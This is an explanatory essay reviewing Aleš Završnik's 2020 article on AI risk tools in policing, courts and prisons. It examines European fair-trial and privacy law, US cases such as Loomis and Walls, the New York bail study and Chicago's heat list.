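# Aleš Završnik's "Criminal justice, artificial intelligence systems, and human rights" (2020)

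## What the article covers and the systems it describes

Police forces, courts and prisons use computer systems to estimate who is likely to commit a crime or miss a court date, and to monitor people in custody. In February 2020 the Slovenian criminologist Aleš Završnik published a 17-page, open-access legal survey of these systems, "Criminal justice, artificial intelligence systems, and human rights", in *ERA Forum*, the journal of the Academy of European Law in Trier. His central question is whether a trial can still be fair when an AI system was involved. This leads him to ask what it means to give reasons for a judgment, and who is accountable for a decision that a judge reached with a machine's help.

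Završnik argues that courts cannot treat these tools like other software. Few people mind if even the builders of an image classifier that recognises cats cannot follow how it works, but people will not accept a detention order as legitimate if they cannot follow the reasoning behind it. He calls this problem opacity, meaning that those affected cannot see how a system reached its output, either because the system is technically complex or because someone withholds the information.

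Završnik follows the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights in defining an AI system as a machine-based system that makes recommendations, predictions or decisions for given objectives. This includes models that people build by hand, so a computerised questionnaire that adds up points can count as well as a neural network. The breadth of the definition matters for his argument because he explains opacity mainly through neural networks, but several of the tools he discusses are far simpler, and outsiders cannot examine them because a company or a ministry keeps the details secret.

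Završnik works at the Institute of Criminology at the Faculty of Law in Ljubljana. He was a senior research fellow there and an associate professor at the university when he published *Algorithmic Surveillance* (2017), a paper on big data and social control. IDSF's *Aleš Završnik*, a conference speaker profile from about 2020, lists him as professor and director of the institute. COBISS's *PhD Aleš Završnik*, his entry in the Slovenian research register, still listed him as a full-time employee of the institute in October 2026 but gave no job title, so it is unclear whether he is still director.

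According to the IDSF profile, he also helped the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body, prepare its 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, and he joined the Council's expert group on AI and criminal law. Much of the article was already in *A.I. and Criminal Justice* (2018), the slides he showed the commission that June, which list the presumption of innocence, the right to cross-examine witnesses and standards of proof among the rights at stake. The article presents the charter he helped prepare as one response to the risks it describes.

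COBISS's *Automated Justice* describes a project Završnik led from 2018 to 2021. The researchers planned to build an experimental sentencing model for Slovenian courts and study where it went wrong, so he is not simply an opponent of the technology.

### The two European legal systems

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Its members are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Someone who believes that a state has violated the Convention can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts.

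Four articles of the European Convention on Human Rights matter here. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial, including the presumption of innocence and the right to examine witnesses. Article 8 protects private life, which limits surveillance and police databases. Article 13 requires an effective remedy before a national authority. Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights, so a claimant must connect the discrimination to one of them.

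Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers the right to an effective remedy and the right to a fair trial. The Charter binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, so parts of ordinary criminal procedure fall outside it.

Završnik discusses both systems under the heading "Human rights compliance of AI systems in the EU", although nearly all the judgments he cites there come from Strasbourg. The heading is loose but defensible. Every EU state is also a party to the Convention, and under Article 52(3) of the Charter, rights that appear in both texts have at least the meaning and scope that the Convention gives them. A Strasbourg ruling on witnesses therefore sets a minimum for the EU as well. But the EU data-protection laws he covers under the same heading do not bind Georgia or Serbia, two Convention states that appear among his examples.

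### Police, courts and prisons

In policing, Završnik distinguishes lists of risky people from maps of risky places. His example of a list is Chicago's "heat list" of people thought likely to commit crimes. For maps, he starts with CompStat, a management method in which officers meet weekly to review recent crime figures. A police officer in Santa Cruz, California, said its weakness is that the map shows last week's crime and everyone assumes next week will look the same. Prediction software recalculates more often and finds the patterns without an officer's help. Završnik is concerned that neither approach considers why crime happens.

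Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in June 2020, four months after the article came out. Završnik goes further than his evidence when he writes that such software has moved from supporting decisions to being the primary decision-maker. In his own policing examples, officers still choose where to patrol and whom to stop.

Završnik also describes research he considers dangerous, in which two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a model on photographs of 1,856 people, half of them convicted of crimes. They reported that lip curvature, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes and the angle between nose and mouth predicted criminality. Završnik calls this "algorithmic phrenology". The model could learn only whom courts had convicted, not who had committed crimes, and Wu and Zhang later conceded that treating convictions as the truth had been a serious oversight.

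Courts use risk scores, given as numbers or categories, to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Završnik's example is a tool from the Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, that uses data from 1.5 million criminal cases to predict how defendants will behave before trial. He says that 21 US jurisdictions were introducing it, but that count came from a 2015 *New York Times* article and was five years old when his article was published.

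Završnik's best European evidence concerns the software that Georgia, Poland, Serbia and Slovakia use to assign cases to judges. None of the four countries gives outsiders access to the algorithm or the source code, and even the judges cannot see how it works. If someone could tamper with the assignment, a party might get the judge it wanted, and nobody outside would be able to tell.

The Estonian example needs correcting. Citing a 2019 article in *Wired*, Završnik reports that Estonia's Ministry of Justice was paying a team to design a "robot judge" for disputes under €7,000, with an appeal to a human. The ministry's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that there had ever been such a project or even the ambition. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia AI Justice Atlas* (2026), Estonia does have a semi-automated procedure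 that issues computer-generated orders in civil small claims of up to €8,000, using information the parties supply. The atlas reports that Estonian courts otherwise use AI mainly for support work such as transcription, anonymisation and document analysis.

The article describes a Chinese high-security jail that was reportedly installing a network to recognise and track every inmate around the clock and alert guards to anything unusual. Prison services also use software to assess which of an offender's problems treatment could change. In the article's Finnish example, prisoners label data to train a company's AI, but the system makes no judgment about them.

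Završnik acknowledges that most of the deployed risk scores he surveys are American. This limits what the article can show about Europe. There, he mostly considers what the law would require if such tools were introduced.

### The New York bail study

The article's main example of a system that works well, at least by its own measure, comes from a study of bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether a machine-learning model could make that choice better than judges.

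Završnik wrongly describes the study as covering 1.36 million pre-trial detention cases. The researchers started with about 1.46 million New York City arrests between 2008 and 2013 and analysed the 758,027 that involved a decision on release.

The researchers trained the model on defendants whom judges had released, using each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The model estimated each person's chance of failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. The researchers then simulated a rule under which the court detains the people with the highest estimated risk.

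Kleinberg and colleagues found that such a rule could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. A city could not achieve both reductions in full. "Crime" in these figures mostly means missed court dates. About 113 of every 1,000 defendants failed to appear under the judges' decisions, and about 85 would have under the model's. The model's results come from a simulation, and no court used it.

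Završnik accepts that the data are persuasive but thinks the resulting decisions might still be less just, partly because any case may depend on a fact outside the model's forty or so variables. Adding that fact as a variable would not solve the problem, because the next case will involve another missing fact.

Kleinberg and colleagues offer a partial reply by training a second model to imitate the judges, predicting from the file alone whom a judge would release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, reports that this model did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. So what judges noticed in the courtroom beyond the file seems, on the whole, to have misled them more than it helped. But this average result does not help a defendant who missed an earlier hearing because of a hospital stay, if the file records only the absence. Završnik is right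 that someone has to be able to hear the defendant's explanation.

He also raises what statisticians call the selective labels problem. Researchers can see whether a released defendant came back to court, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. Suppose that judges release teenagers only when a parent comes to the hearing, and that the file records age but not parents. A model trained on the released teenagers will predict that teenagers return to court, and it will be wrong about the ones in jail. D'Amour (2025) makes the general point in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

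Kleinberg and colleagues answer this objection best, because they designed much of their method around it. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were therefore all known. They then used the model to choose people from that group to detain, riskiest first, until the detention rate matched that of a stricter judge. The real strict judges had chosen much less carefully. According to *Man and machine*, the extra people they jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk.

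But the method works only for detaining more people. The researchers also needed outcomes for people whom judges had jailed and the model would release to produce the headline figures. They estimated these from released defendants with similar records, then checked how much the results would change if the jailed group was riskier. The gains remained, but the estimates are still something of a guess. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in such outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. Newer statistical methods of the kind D'Amour discusses make the evaluation more rigorous, but they cannot show what a jailed person would have done if released.

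Završnik also argues that reducing crime is only one goal of criminal justice, and that a fair procedure is just as important. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care about things the model does not predict, such as violent crime or racial inequality. They tested both and found that the rule could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

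The economist Ashesh Rambachan later applied a harder test to the same 758,027 decisions. The test was whether a judge's choices could make sense under a broad range of possible aims, assuming the judge understood the risks correctly. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported, from an early version of the work, that the choices of at least 32% of judges could not. In the version published in 2024, the figure is at least 20%. Different values therefore do not explain all of the judges' errors. Rambachan stressed, however, that a more accurate system would not necessarily be better, since that depends on what criminal justice is for.

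Someone also has to decide how much risk is too much, because a prediction only estimates the risk. New York judges now receive recommendations from a different tool, the Pretrial Release Assessment. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reviewed 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023 and found that the tool recommended release on a simple promise to return in 88% of cases. That percentage would have changed if the cut-off had been set elsewhere, even with the same scores.

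In their bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues measured missed court dates, crime, detention and racial disparities. They did not examine procedure, including whether a defendant could find out what information the model had used or get a mistake in the file corrected before the judge ruled.

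## Whether a defendant can challenge a risk score

Završnik argues that courts should interpret Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights to include a defendant's right to examine a risk score. He bases this argument on the rules for witnesses.

Završnik concludes that the right to examine witnesses in Article 6(3)(d), known as the right to confrontation, should cover a risk score that influences the outcome, even though no person gave that score in evidence. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a statement counts as prosecution evidence if a conviction rests on it to a material degree, whatever national law calls it. The Court also interprets "witness" broadly. The right covers experts and victims, and the Court has extended it to documents and computer files.

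Završnik compares an opaque AI system to an anonymous witness. A defendant cannot show that an unknown accuser holds a grudge, or that a system whose workings are hidden used wrong data or gave too much weight to something trivial. Courts accept anonymous witnesses only as a last resort and under strict conditions, and he would apply the same limits to opaque tools. He would also let the defence examine the data and rules behind a score. In probation cases, he thinks a convicted person should be able to question everything from the data to the overall design of the model. He accepts that courts may balance this right against the benefit of more accurate predictions, so some parts of a system could remain secret.

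### How Strasbourg treats evidence the defence cannot test

The leading case is *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011), heard by the European Court of Human Rights. English courts had convicted two men partly on statements that were read out at trial because one witness had died and the other was too frightened to testify.

The Court first asks whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence. Death is a good reason, and fear can be one too, but the trial court has to investigate the fear and consider alternatives such as anonymity. Reading out a statement from someone the defence has never questioned must be a last resort.

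Next, the Court looks at how much the statement mattered. Evidence is "decisive" if it is likely to determine the outcome, which becomes less likely as the other evidence gets stronger. The Court used to treat a conviction as unfair if it rested solely or decisively on an untested statement, but it gave up that automatic rule in *Al-Khawaja*. Such a conviction can now stand if there were enough safeguards ("counterbalancing factors") for the trial court to assess fairly whether the evidence was reliable. Al-Khawaja lost because other witnesses supported the dead woman's account, while Tahery won because nothing comparable supported the statement against him.

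The Court refined the test in *Schatschaschwili v. Germany*, summarised in its *Information Note 191* (2015). The lack of a good reason for a witness's absence does not make a trial unfair by itself, but it counts heavily against its fairness. Safeguards are also necessary when the evidence carried significant weight without being clearly decisive. Two robbery victims in the case had gone home to Latvia and refused to testify. The German court had tried hard to hear them and had examined their earlier statements carefully. The Court still found the trial unfair, by nine votes to eight, partly because the prosecution could have appointed a lawyer for the accused to attend the investigating judge's interview with the victims but did not.

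To see how the test might work for a risk score, suppose a court has convicted a defendant, Maja, of burglary. The judge could give her probation, but a commercial tool rates her risk of reoffending at 8 out of 10, and the judge sends her to prison. Her lawyer knows the score but nothing about how the tool produced it.

The company wants secrecy to protect its product. That is a much weaker reason than a witness's death or fear of violence, because the company could answer questions and prefers not to. How much the score mattered depends on the rest of Maja's file. If she has five earlier burglaries and broke the terms of her last probation, the judge had plenty of other grounds for the decision. If this is her first conviction and the judge mentioned little besides the score, the score was probably decisive.

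The safeguards would then have to make up for what Maja's lawyer cannot test. Suppose the tool counted four earlier arrests, one of which belonged to another woman with the same name. Maja can catch this mistake if she sees the information entered about her, but someone has to run the tool again with three arrests to see whether the mistake changed her score. Someone also has to compare past scores in her country with what people there went on to do, to see whether an 8 means much. An expert could make both checks without publishing the company's formula. The defence would need the formula itself for other arguments, such as that the tool penalises Maja for where she lives.

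A warning to the judge about the tool's limits would help the defendant much less. In *Al-Khawaja*, the European Court of Human Rights recalled an older Dutch case in which the trial courts had treated anonymous statements with caution. The Court had found that this caution was hardly a proper substitute for observing the witnesses directly.

### What Loomis and Walls could see

Two American courts have ruled on how much of a risk assessment a defendant may see, and Završnik describes their findings as opposite. The better-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

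Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision. Završnik mistakenly writes that the court refused to release Loomis on parole. Parole is early release from prison, and the judge was still deciding whether to send Loomis there.

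Loomis saw his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including an entry of 12 earlier arrests. Neither he nor the judge could see how COMPAS turned the answers into scores, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis said the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled without finding out who was right.

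The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. This gave him little opportunity to challenge the scores, because he could say that he was not dangerous but could not show where the calculation had gone wrong.

The court barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and required them to give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the scores. Reports with COMPAS scores must also warn judges that the tool's workings are a trade secret and that no study has tested it on Wisconsin offenders. These warnings would probably not satisfy the European Court of Human Rights if a score had been decisive.

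In Loomis's case the court concluded that the score had carried little or no weight. It relied on the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, although the judge had listed the risk assessment among the reasons for refusing probation at sentencing. The court therefore never had to decide what a defendant may see when a score does affect the sentence.

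Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS. Using an opaque tool is hardly a last resort if such a simple model predicts arrests equally well.

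A year later, the Kansas Court of Appeals decided *State v Walls* (2017). John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the standard sentence was probation. He scored as high risk on a questionnaire called the LSI-R. Under Kansas law, this rating allowed the judge to place him with community corrections, a service for riskier offenders, instead of the usual court officers. Walls objected that he had no history of violence and no drug or alcohol problem, and his lawyer asked to see the completed questionnaire. The judge gave them only the cover page, which showed numbers under general headings.

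The Kansas Court of Appeals set the sentence aside. It ordered the lower court to let Walls see the questions, his answers and the score for each one. But it excluded proprietary material from the order, because Walls had not asked for any.

So Walls had to appeal to get most of what Loomis had from the start. Unlike Loomis, he also won access to the score for each answer, which lets a defendant check the total on a questionnaire that adds up points. But neither court made a company reveal its method, and a judge could follow both rulings without contradiction. The score also played a different role in each case, since Kansas law did not allow the judge to choose community corrections without a sufficiently high rating, whereas the Wisconsin judge said that the score had changed nothing. "Opposite" is therefore too strong a word for the two rulings. The Kansas opinion is also unpublished,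 so it does not bind other courts.

Završnik's main example of opacity is the neural network, but neither defendant faced one. Walls could not see a document that the court already had, and the remedy was to disclose it. Loomis could not examine how the tool worked because that was a trade secret. In such a case, a court could let an expert examine the tool under a duty of confidentiality, or a government could refuse to buy tools whose workings are secret. With a neural network, the defence might receive all the code and still not understand how the system produced the score. Someone would have to test the system's results, or the court would have to use a simpler tool.

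### Whether the comparison with witnesses holds

Cross-examination exists largely to expose witnesses who lie, misremember or contradict themselves, which a model does not do in the way a person does. The defence can still test a model, and in one respect it can do so better than with a witness, because an expert can change one answer and see how the score changes. A lawyer cannot rerun an event to find out what a witness would have seen under different conditions. The reasoning in *Al-Khawaja* also does not depend on the witness being human. The Court explained that absent and anonymous witnesses raise the same basic problem, since a defendant needs an effective opportunity to challenge the evidence and test its reliability.

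A bigger difficulty is that Završnik writes about a score as the basis of a conviction, but none of his examples is of this kind. Courts use these scores at other stages, to decide on bail, sentencing and release, and the Convention treats each of these decisions differently.

Article 6 still applies at sentencing, so Maja could rely on its general guarantee of a fair hearing. But the Court designed the *Al-Khawaja* test for convictions and would have to adapt it. National rules of evidence may also be looser after conviction. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to consider whether COMPAS met the trial standard for scientific evidence, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

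Article 5, the right to liberty, governs detention before trial and entitles detainees to have a court review whether their detention is lawful. In *Garcia Alva v. Germany* (2001), the Strasbourg Court held that the defence must have access to the documents essential for challenging the detention's lawfulness. A risk score that persuaded a judge to refuse bail seems to fit this description. Prisoners who seek early release from a fixed sentence usually have the least protection, because the original judgment already justifies their detention.

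Završnik's best reply would be to rely less on the argument about witnesses and more on equality of arms, which he mentions but does not develop. This principle requires that each side have a reasonable chance to present its case without a substantial disadvantage against the other. If a prosecutor can use a score to argue for prison, the defence therefore needs a way to challenge it. The principle applies to reviews of detention as well as to trials, and applying it does not require deciding whether software is a witness.

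Even this reply has a gap when neither side knows how a tool works, as in Loomis's case, because the state can say that both are equally ignorant. The defence would then need to rely on the related right to adversarial proceedings, which lets each party know and comment on whatever may influence the court.

### Electronic evidence and trade secrets

*Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), which Završnik does not discuss, is the Strasbourg judgment that best supports this version of the argument. The Court's registry summarised it in a background paper for judges, *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). After an Icelandic bank collapsed in 2008, prosecutors investigating its senior staff collected a vast amount of data and searched it with software called Clearwell. The bankers had no say in the search and could not run their own.

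The Court accepted that prosecutors may need to sift so much material, but it called giving the defence a say in the search criteria an important safeguard. It also said that refusing the defence further searches of data the prosecution had already tagged would, in principle, raise an issue. If defendants should have a say in how software selects documents, then arguably they should also be able to question how software selects people for prison. The bankers lost on this point, however, because the lack of access had not made their trial unfair overall.

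The defendant won in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, and the decisive evidence was data about his use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. He did not get full and timely access to the data, and the courts did not address vital points in his case. According to the European Court of Human Rights paper, the Strasbourg judges noted that complex technology can make it harder for national courts to establish whether electronic evidence is authentic and accurate.

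This supports Završnik's concern about machine output that nobody can test. But the ByLock data were supposed to record past use of the app, and an expert with complete records might be able to establish whether Yalçınkaya had used it. A risk score is a forecast, and no records could establish whether Maja will commit another burglary. Her lawyer would have to challenge how reliable such forecasts are in general and whether the tool had the right facts about her.

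The Court has not yet ruled on a risk score. Judge Saadet Yüksel told its January 2025 seminar that it had not heard a case directly about AI and human rights, according to the proceedings, *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 50 latest entries on the Court's list of selected fair-trial cases, *Article 6 Criminal*, run from October 2023 to 3 November 2026, and none describes a dispute over an algorithmic score. The digital disputes on the list concern matters such as emails from a third party's mailbox and a suspect's refusal to give police the codes to his phones. The list does not cover national courts.

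At the same seminar, Vytautas Mizaras, a judge of Lithuania's Constitutional Court, took a position close to Završnik's. He said that when a judge intends to rely on an AI tool, the affected party should have access to the algorithm and be able to challenge its scientific validity, the weight it gives to different factors and any errors. Mizaras was giving his own view, but it is not independent support for Završnik's position because he took this point from the Council of Europe's 2018 charter, which Završnik had helped prepare.

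Mizaras also warned that as the tools become more complex, parties will need computer experts to explain them, and richer parties will find it easier to hire one. Access to the model may not help a defendant like Maja much unless legal aid pays for someone who can test it.

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with trade secrets more directly, though in a case about consumer credit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had used the personal data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claims some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer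 may see.

That would have been a better way to handle COMPAS than leaving everyone in the courtroom unaware of how it worked. But the ruling interprets the EU's general data-protection law, which does not cover the work of police and criminal courts. A separate directive covers that work, and its right of access does not expressly include an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision.

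### Software that assigns cases to judges

Završnik also applies fair-trial law to the secret case-assignment software in Poland and three other countries. He relies on the right to a randomly selected judge, which requires courts to set their case-assignment rules in advance.

Article 6 requires an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. This requirement can protect against manipulation even though the article does not mention random selection. In *DMD Group v. Slovakia* (2010), the Strasbourg Court found a violation after a court president had reassigned a case to himself.

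Secrecy is even harder to justify for this software than for a commercial risk score, because knowing the rules of a fair lottery doesn't make people more likely to win it, provided that they cannot predict or repeat the draw.

Poland has at least partly opened its system since the research Završnik cites. In April 2021 its Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information, and the Ministry of Justice released a description of it later that year. The description shows lawyers how the draw is supposed to work, but they would also need the source code and a record of the draw to check whether the software followed those rules in a particular case.

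## Suspicion based on prediction: innocence, discrimination and surveillance

A defendant can ask a court to disclose a risk score, but most people flagged by police software never reach a court, and many never learn they were flagged. Završnik thinks flagging people this way infringes the presumption of innocence, the right of a person charged with an offence to be treated as innocent until proved guilty. In his view, it directs police attention at people because of whom they know and where they live, regardless of what they have done. He makes the argument in a single paragraph, with one example from Chicago and one from Germany.

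### Robert McDaniel and Chicago's "heat list"

In 2013 a Chicago police commander visited 22-year-old Robert McDaniel at home and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had one misdemeanour conviction and several arrests on suspicion of minor offences, according to Gorner's *Chicago Tribune* report from that year, *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence*. Gorner thought McDaniel was probably on the heat list because someone had shot and killed a friend of his from childhood. Police had once arrested the two of them together over marijuana. Završnik, who takes the case from the American writer Cathy O'Neil, calls McDaniel a high-school student, but he had dropped out.

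Završnik says the program picked McDaniel because of his social network and his home in a poor and dangerous neighbourhood. He is right about the network. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that the first version of the model used only two numbers: how many homicide victims a person had previously been arrested with, and how many others had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. The model did not use addresses, but the police planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district, so where someone lived could still decide whether they made the list.

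The model also predicted the victims of killings rather than the perpetrators, but the police treated everyone on the list as a "person of interest".

Saunders and colleagues studied what happened to the 426 people whom the police listed in March 2013. The police would not choose people at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 other people with arrest records and a link to a homicide victim. They weighted this group to resemble the listed people in age, criminal record and risk score, and followed both groups for a year.

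People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this estimate is based on the arrests of only nine people on the list and five in the matched group. Homicides in Chicago fell after the list came out, but they had already been falling. Only three of the 405 people killed in the city over the following year were on the list.

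District commanders had received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and most told officers to make contact. The police told Saunders and colleagues that after a shooting they looked at the people on the list as possible suspects. They were using a list of likely victims to find suspects, which is much the kind of shift that worries Završnik. But the extra arrests may have caught people who had fired a gun, and the study could not show whether they did. McDaniel was also an unusual case, because people on the list had about 19 earlier arrests on average.

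Fortune (2016) reported that Hollywood blamed the failure more on how the police ran the programme than on the idea of predictive policing. The programme did not improve much as it grew. By July 2018 it had scored 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). It scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, so someone arrested for speeding could have a score but a gunshot victim with no arrests could not.

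The scores counted arrests even when the case had ended in an acquittal or without charges, and the police left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019. People whom officers had warned because of their scores could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even if they had never been convicted of a crime. The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that the programme may in effect have punished people for crimes they had not been convicted of. These findings are better evidence for Završnik's argument than McDaniel's case, but they came out only weeks before his article. The police had ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

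Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, which relays a 2021 investigation by *The Verge*, reports that neighbours saw the police visit McDaniel and took him for an informer. Gunmen later shot him twice, the second time in August 2020. The police attention seems to have created much of the risk that the model had predicted.

### The German search for "sleepers"

Završnik's other example is the "sleeping terrorist", which was a police search profile, although he describes it as a concept in German anti-terrorist legislation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police looked for men aged 18 to 40 who were Muslim, were current or former students, and came from one of a list of mostly Muslim countries. Officials had written these fixed criteria, so a computer only had to filter the records.

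According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006*, police in North Rhine-Westphalia collected about 5.2 million records from universities, residents' registration offices and the central register of foreigners, and 11,004 matched the profile. Police then compared the matches from all over Germany with other data, such as lists of people with pilot licences, but found no sleepers.

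A Moroccan student in Duisburg challenged the search and won. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the police law but ruled that the lower courts had applied it too loosely. Police could run such a search only if facts pointed to a specific danger, such as an attack that someone was preparing. The general threat of terrorism after 2001 was not enough.

Završnik says the sleeper concept infringed the presumption of innocence, but the student won the case based on the right to informational self-determination, which gives people control over their personal data. The difference matters because the presumption of innocence is harder to apply to someone nobody has accused.

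### Whether the presumption of innocence applies

Article 6(2) of the European Convention protects "everyone charged with a criminal offence". The Strasbourg Court interprets "charged" broadly, so a person can count as charged before any formal indictment if the authorities' suspicion has substantially affected their situation. But the suspicion still has to concern an offence that somebody has supposedly committed. The commander who visited McDaniel did not accuse him of an offence, nor did the police accuse the thousands of students they put into a database. So on the ordinary reading, Article 6(2) covers neither of Završnik's examples.

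Some scholars interpret the presumption of innocence more broadly. The philosopher Antony Duff has argued that the presumption at trial is one form of a broader civic trust, and that the state should also presume that citizens will not commit crimes in future unless their own conduct gives it reason to think otherwise. If Duff is right, the police wronged McDaniel when they warned him because of a friend's death.

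But police also do much reasonable work without evidence against anyone. Suppose a gang has killed two brothers and an officer visits the third to warn him that he may be next. The officer is acting on a prediction about a man because of his family, and most people would want the officer to go. Duff's principle therefore needs some limit. It could allow a warning but forbid repeated home visits or a harsher charge. We would then have to ask how much evidence the police need to impose a given burden, as courts already do in privacy cases.

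The Strasbourg Court has linked the presumption of innocence to the right to private life under Article 8. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), it found a violation of Article 8 where police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people who had not been convicted. Part of its concern was that police were treating people entitled to the presumption of innocence like convicted offenders. Article 8 seems the best legal basis for Završnik's complaint, because it does not require a charge and still allows a court to consider the stigma of being treated as a likely criminal.

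Equality law offers a different kind of protection. In the data that Saunders and colleagues used, 77% of the people on the Chicago list were African American, compared with about a third of the city's residents. But the share was almost the same, 77.5%, among the other people with arrest records and a link to a homicide victim. Ranking people within this group therefore added little or no racial disparity. Most of the disparity came from who had been killed and whom police had arrested. A discrimination claim would have to challenge the use of arrest records itself, and the police could reply that gun violence mostly affected the same communities.

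McDaniel could make a privacy claim without any such comparison by arguing that one marijuana arrest with a friend who later died was too little to justify the attention.

### Labels that lower the standard of proof

Završnik also objects to the labels themselves, such as "person of interest". Criminal procedure sets a standard of proof for each step the state takes against a person, rising from reasonable suspicion for an arrest to proof of guilt for a conviction. A person of interest is not yet a suspect, so police can start paying attention to someone without meeting any of these standards.

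In *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. the United Kingdom* (1990), police had arrested two people with terrorism convictions from about seven years earlier. The Strasbourg Court held that old convictions could support the suspicion needed for an arrest but could not be its only basis. A link to a dead friend is weaker evidence than a terrorism conviction, so it certainly could not justify an arrest on its own. But police do not need reasonable suspicion to knock on someone's door, so the label can still lead to a visit.

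Završnik adds that the term "sleeping terrorist" conflicts with *lex certa*, the principle that the law must define crimes precisely. This is less convincing, because the principle protects people from punishment for vaguely defined offences, and no German court could convict anyone of being a sleeper. Vague labels are still a problem under privacy law, which requires clear rules on when the police may collect and analyse personal data.

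### Over-policing and under-policing

Discrimination can also come from where police patrol. Završnik describes a "vicious circle" in which police patrol the areas with the most recorded crime, find more crime there and then patrol them even more.

Suppose that two districts, North and South, each have 100 crimes a month and that each patrol notices five of them. The police begin with six patrols in North and four in South, so they record 30 crimes in North and 20 in South. They then divide the patrols according to recorded crime, which keeps the same split. After a year they have recorded 360 crimes in North and 240 in South, and they could not tell from the data that the real numbers are equal.

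In this version the gap stays the same, but it grows if the software moves one more patrol each month to the district with more recorded crime. North then has seven patrols and records 35 crimes to South's 15. A month later it has eight patrols and records 40 crimes to South's 10.

Crime reports from residents weaken the loop. If victims in each district report 20 more crimes that no patrol saw, the first month's count is 50 to 40. Dividing the patrols in proportion to that count lowers North's share from 60% to about 56%, and the share keeps moving towards half. So the danger is greatest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. Završnik does not make this distinction, but it means that his vicious circle is a greater risk for some tools than for others.

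The Markup (2021) drew on a collection of more than seven million predictions from PredPol, a widely used American program that predicts where crime will happen. It found that the software tended to target neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. This pattern could result from a feedback loop or from victims in those neighbourhoods reporting more crime, and the predictions alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

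European police use similar tools. Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that 32 British police forces had used systems that predict where crime will happen and 11 had used systems that assess individuals. The same year, Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, published documents about a project at Britain's Ministry of Justice to predict who would commit murder. The ministry said the project was only research and used data on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch said the data-sharing agreement also covered victims. These findings do not measure how often prediction leads to a feedback loop.

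Privacy law offers little help against a tool that ranks streets, because the tool may use no personal data. Equality law fits this harm better. A resident of North whom the police keep stopping could argue that the patrols place a heavier burden on one ethnic group without good reason. The resident would still need evidence of how much crime South really has, and the police records don't provide it.

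Završnik considers under-policing even more serious. Police who concentrate on street crime pay less attention to fraud in offices, and software trained on their records will not correct this. In some countries, including Slovenia, prosecutors must in principle pursue every crime they can prove. Završnik argues that selective policing undermines this duty, because prosecutors never hear about crimes that nobody looks for. He thinks it also gradually changes what people regard as serious crime.

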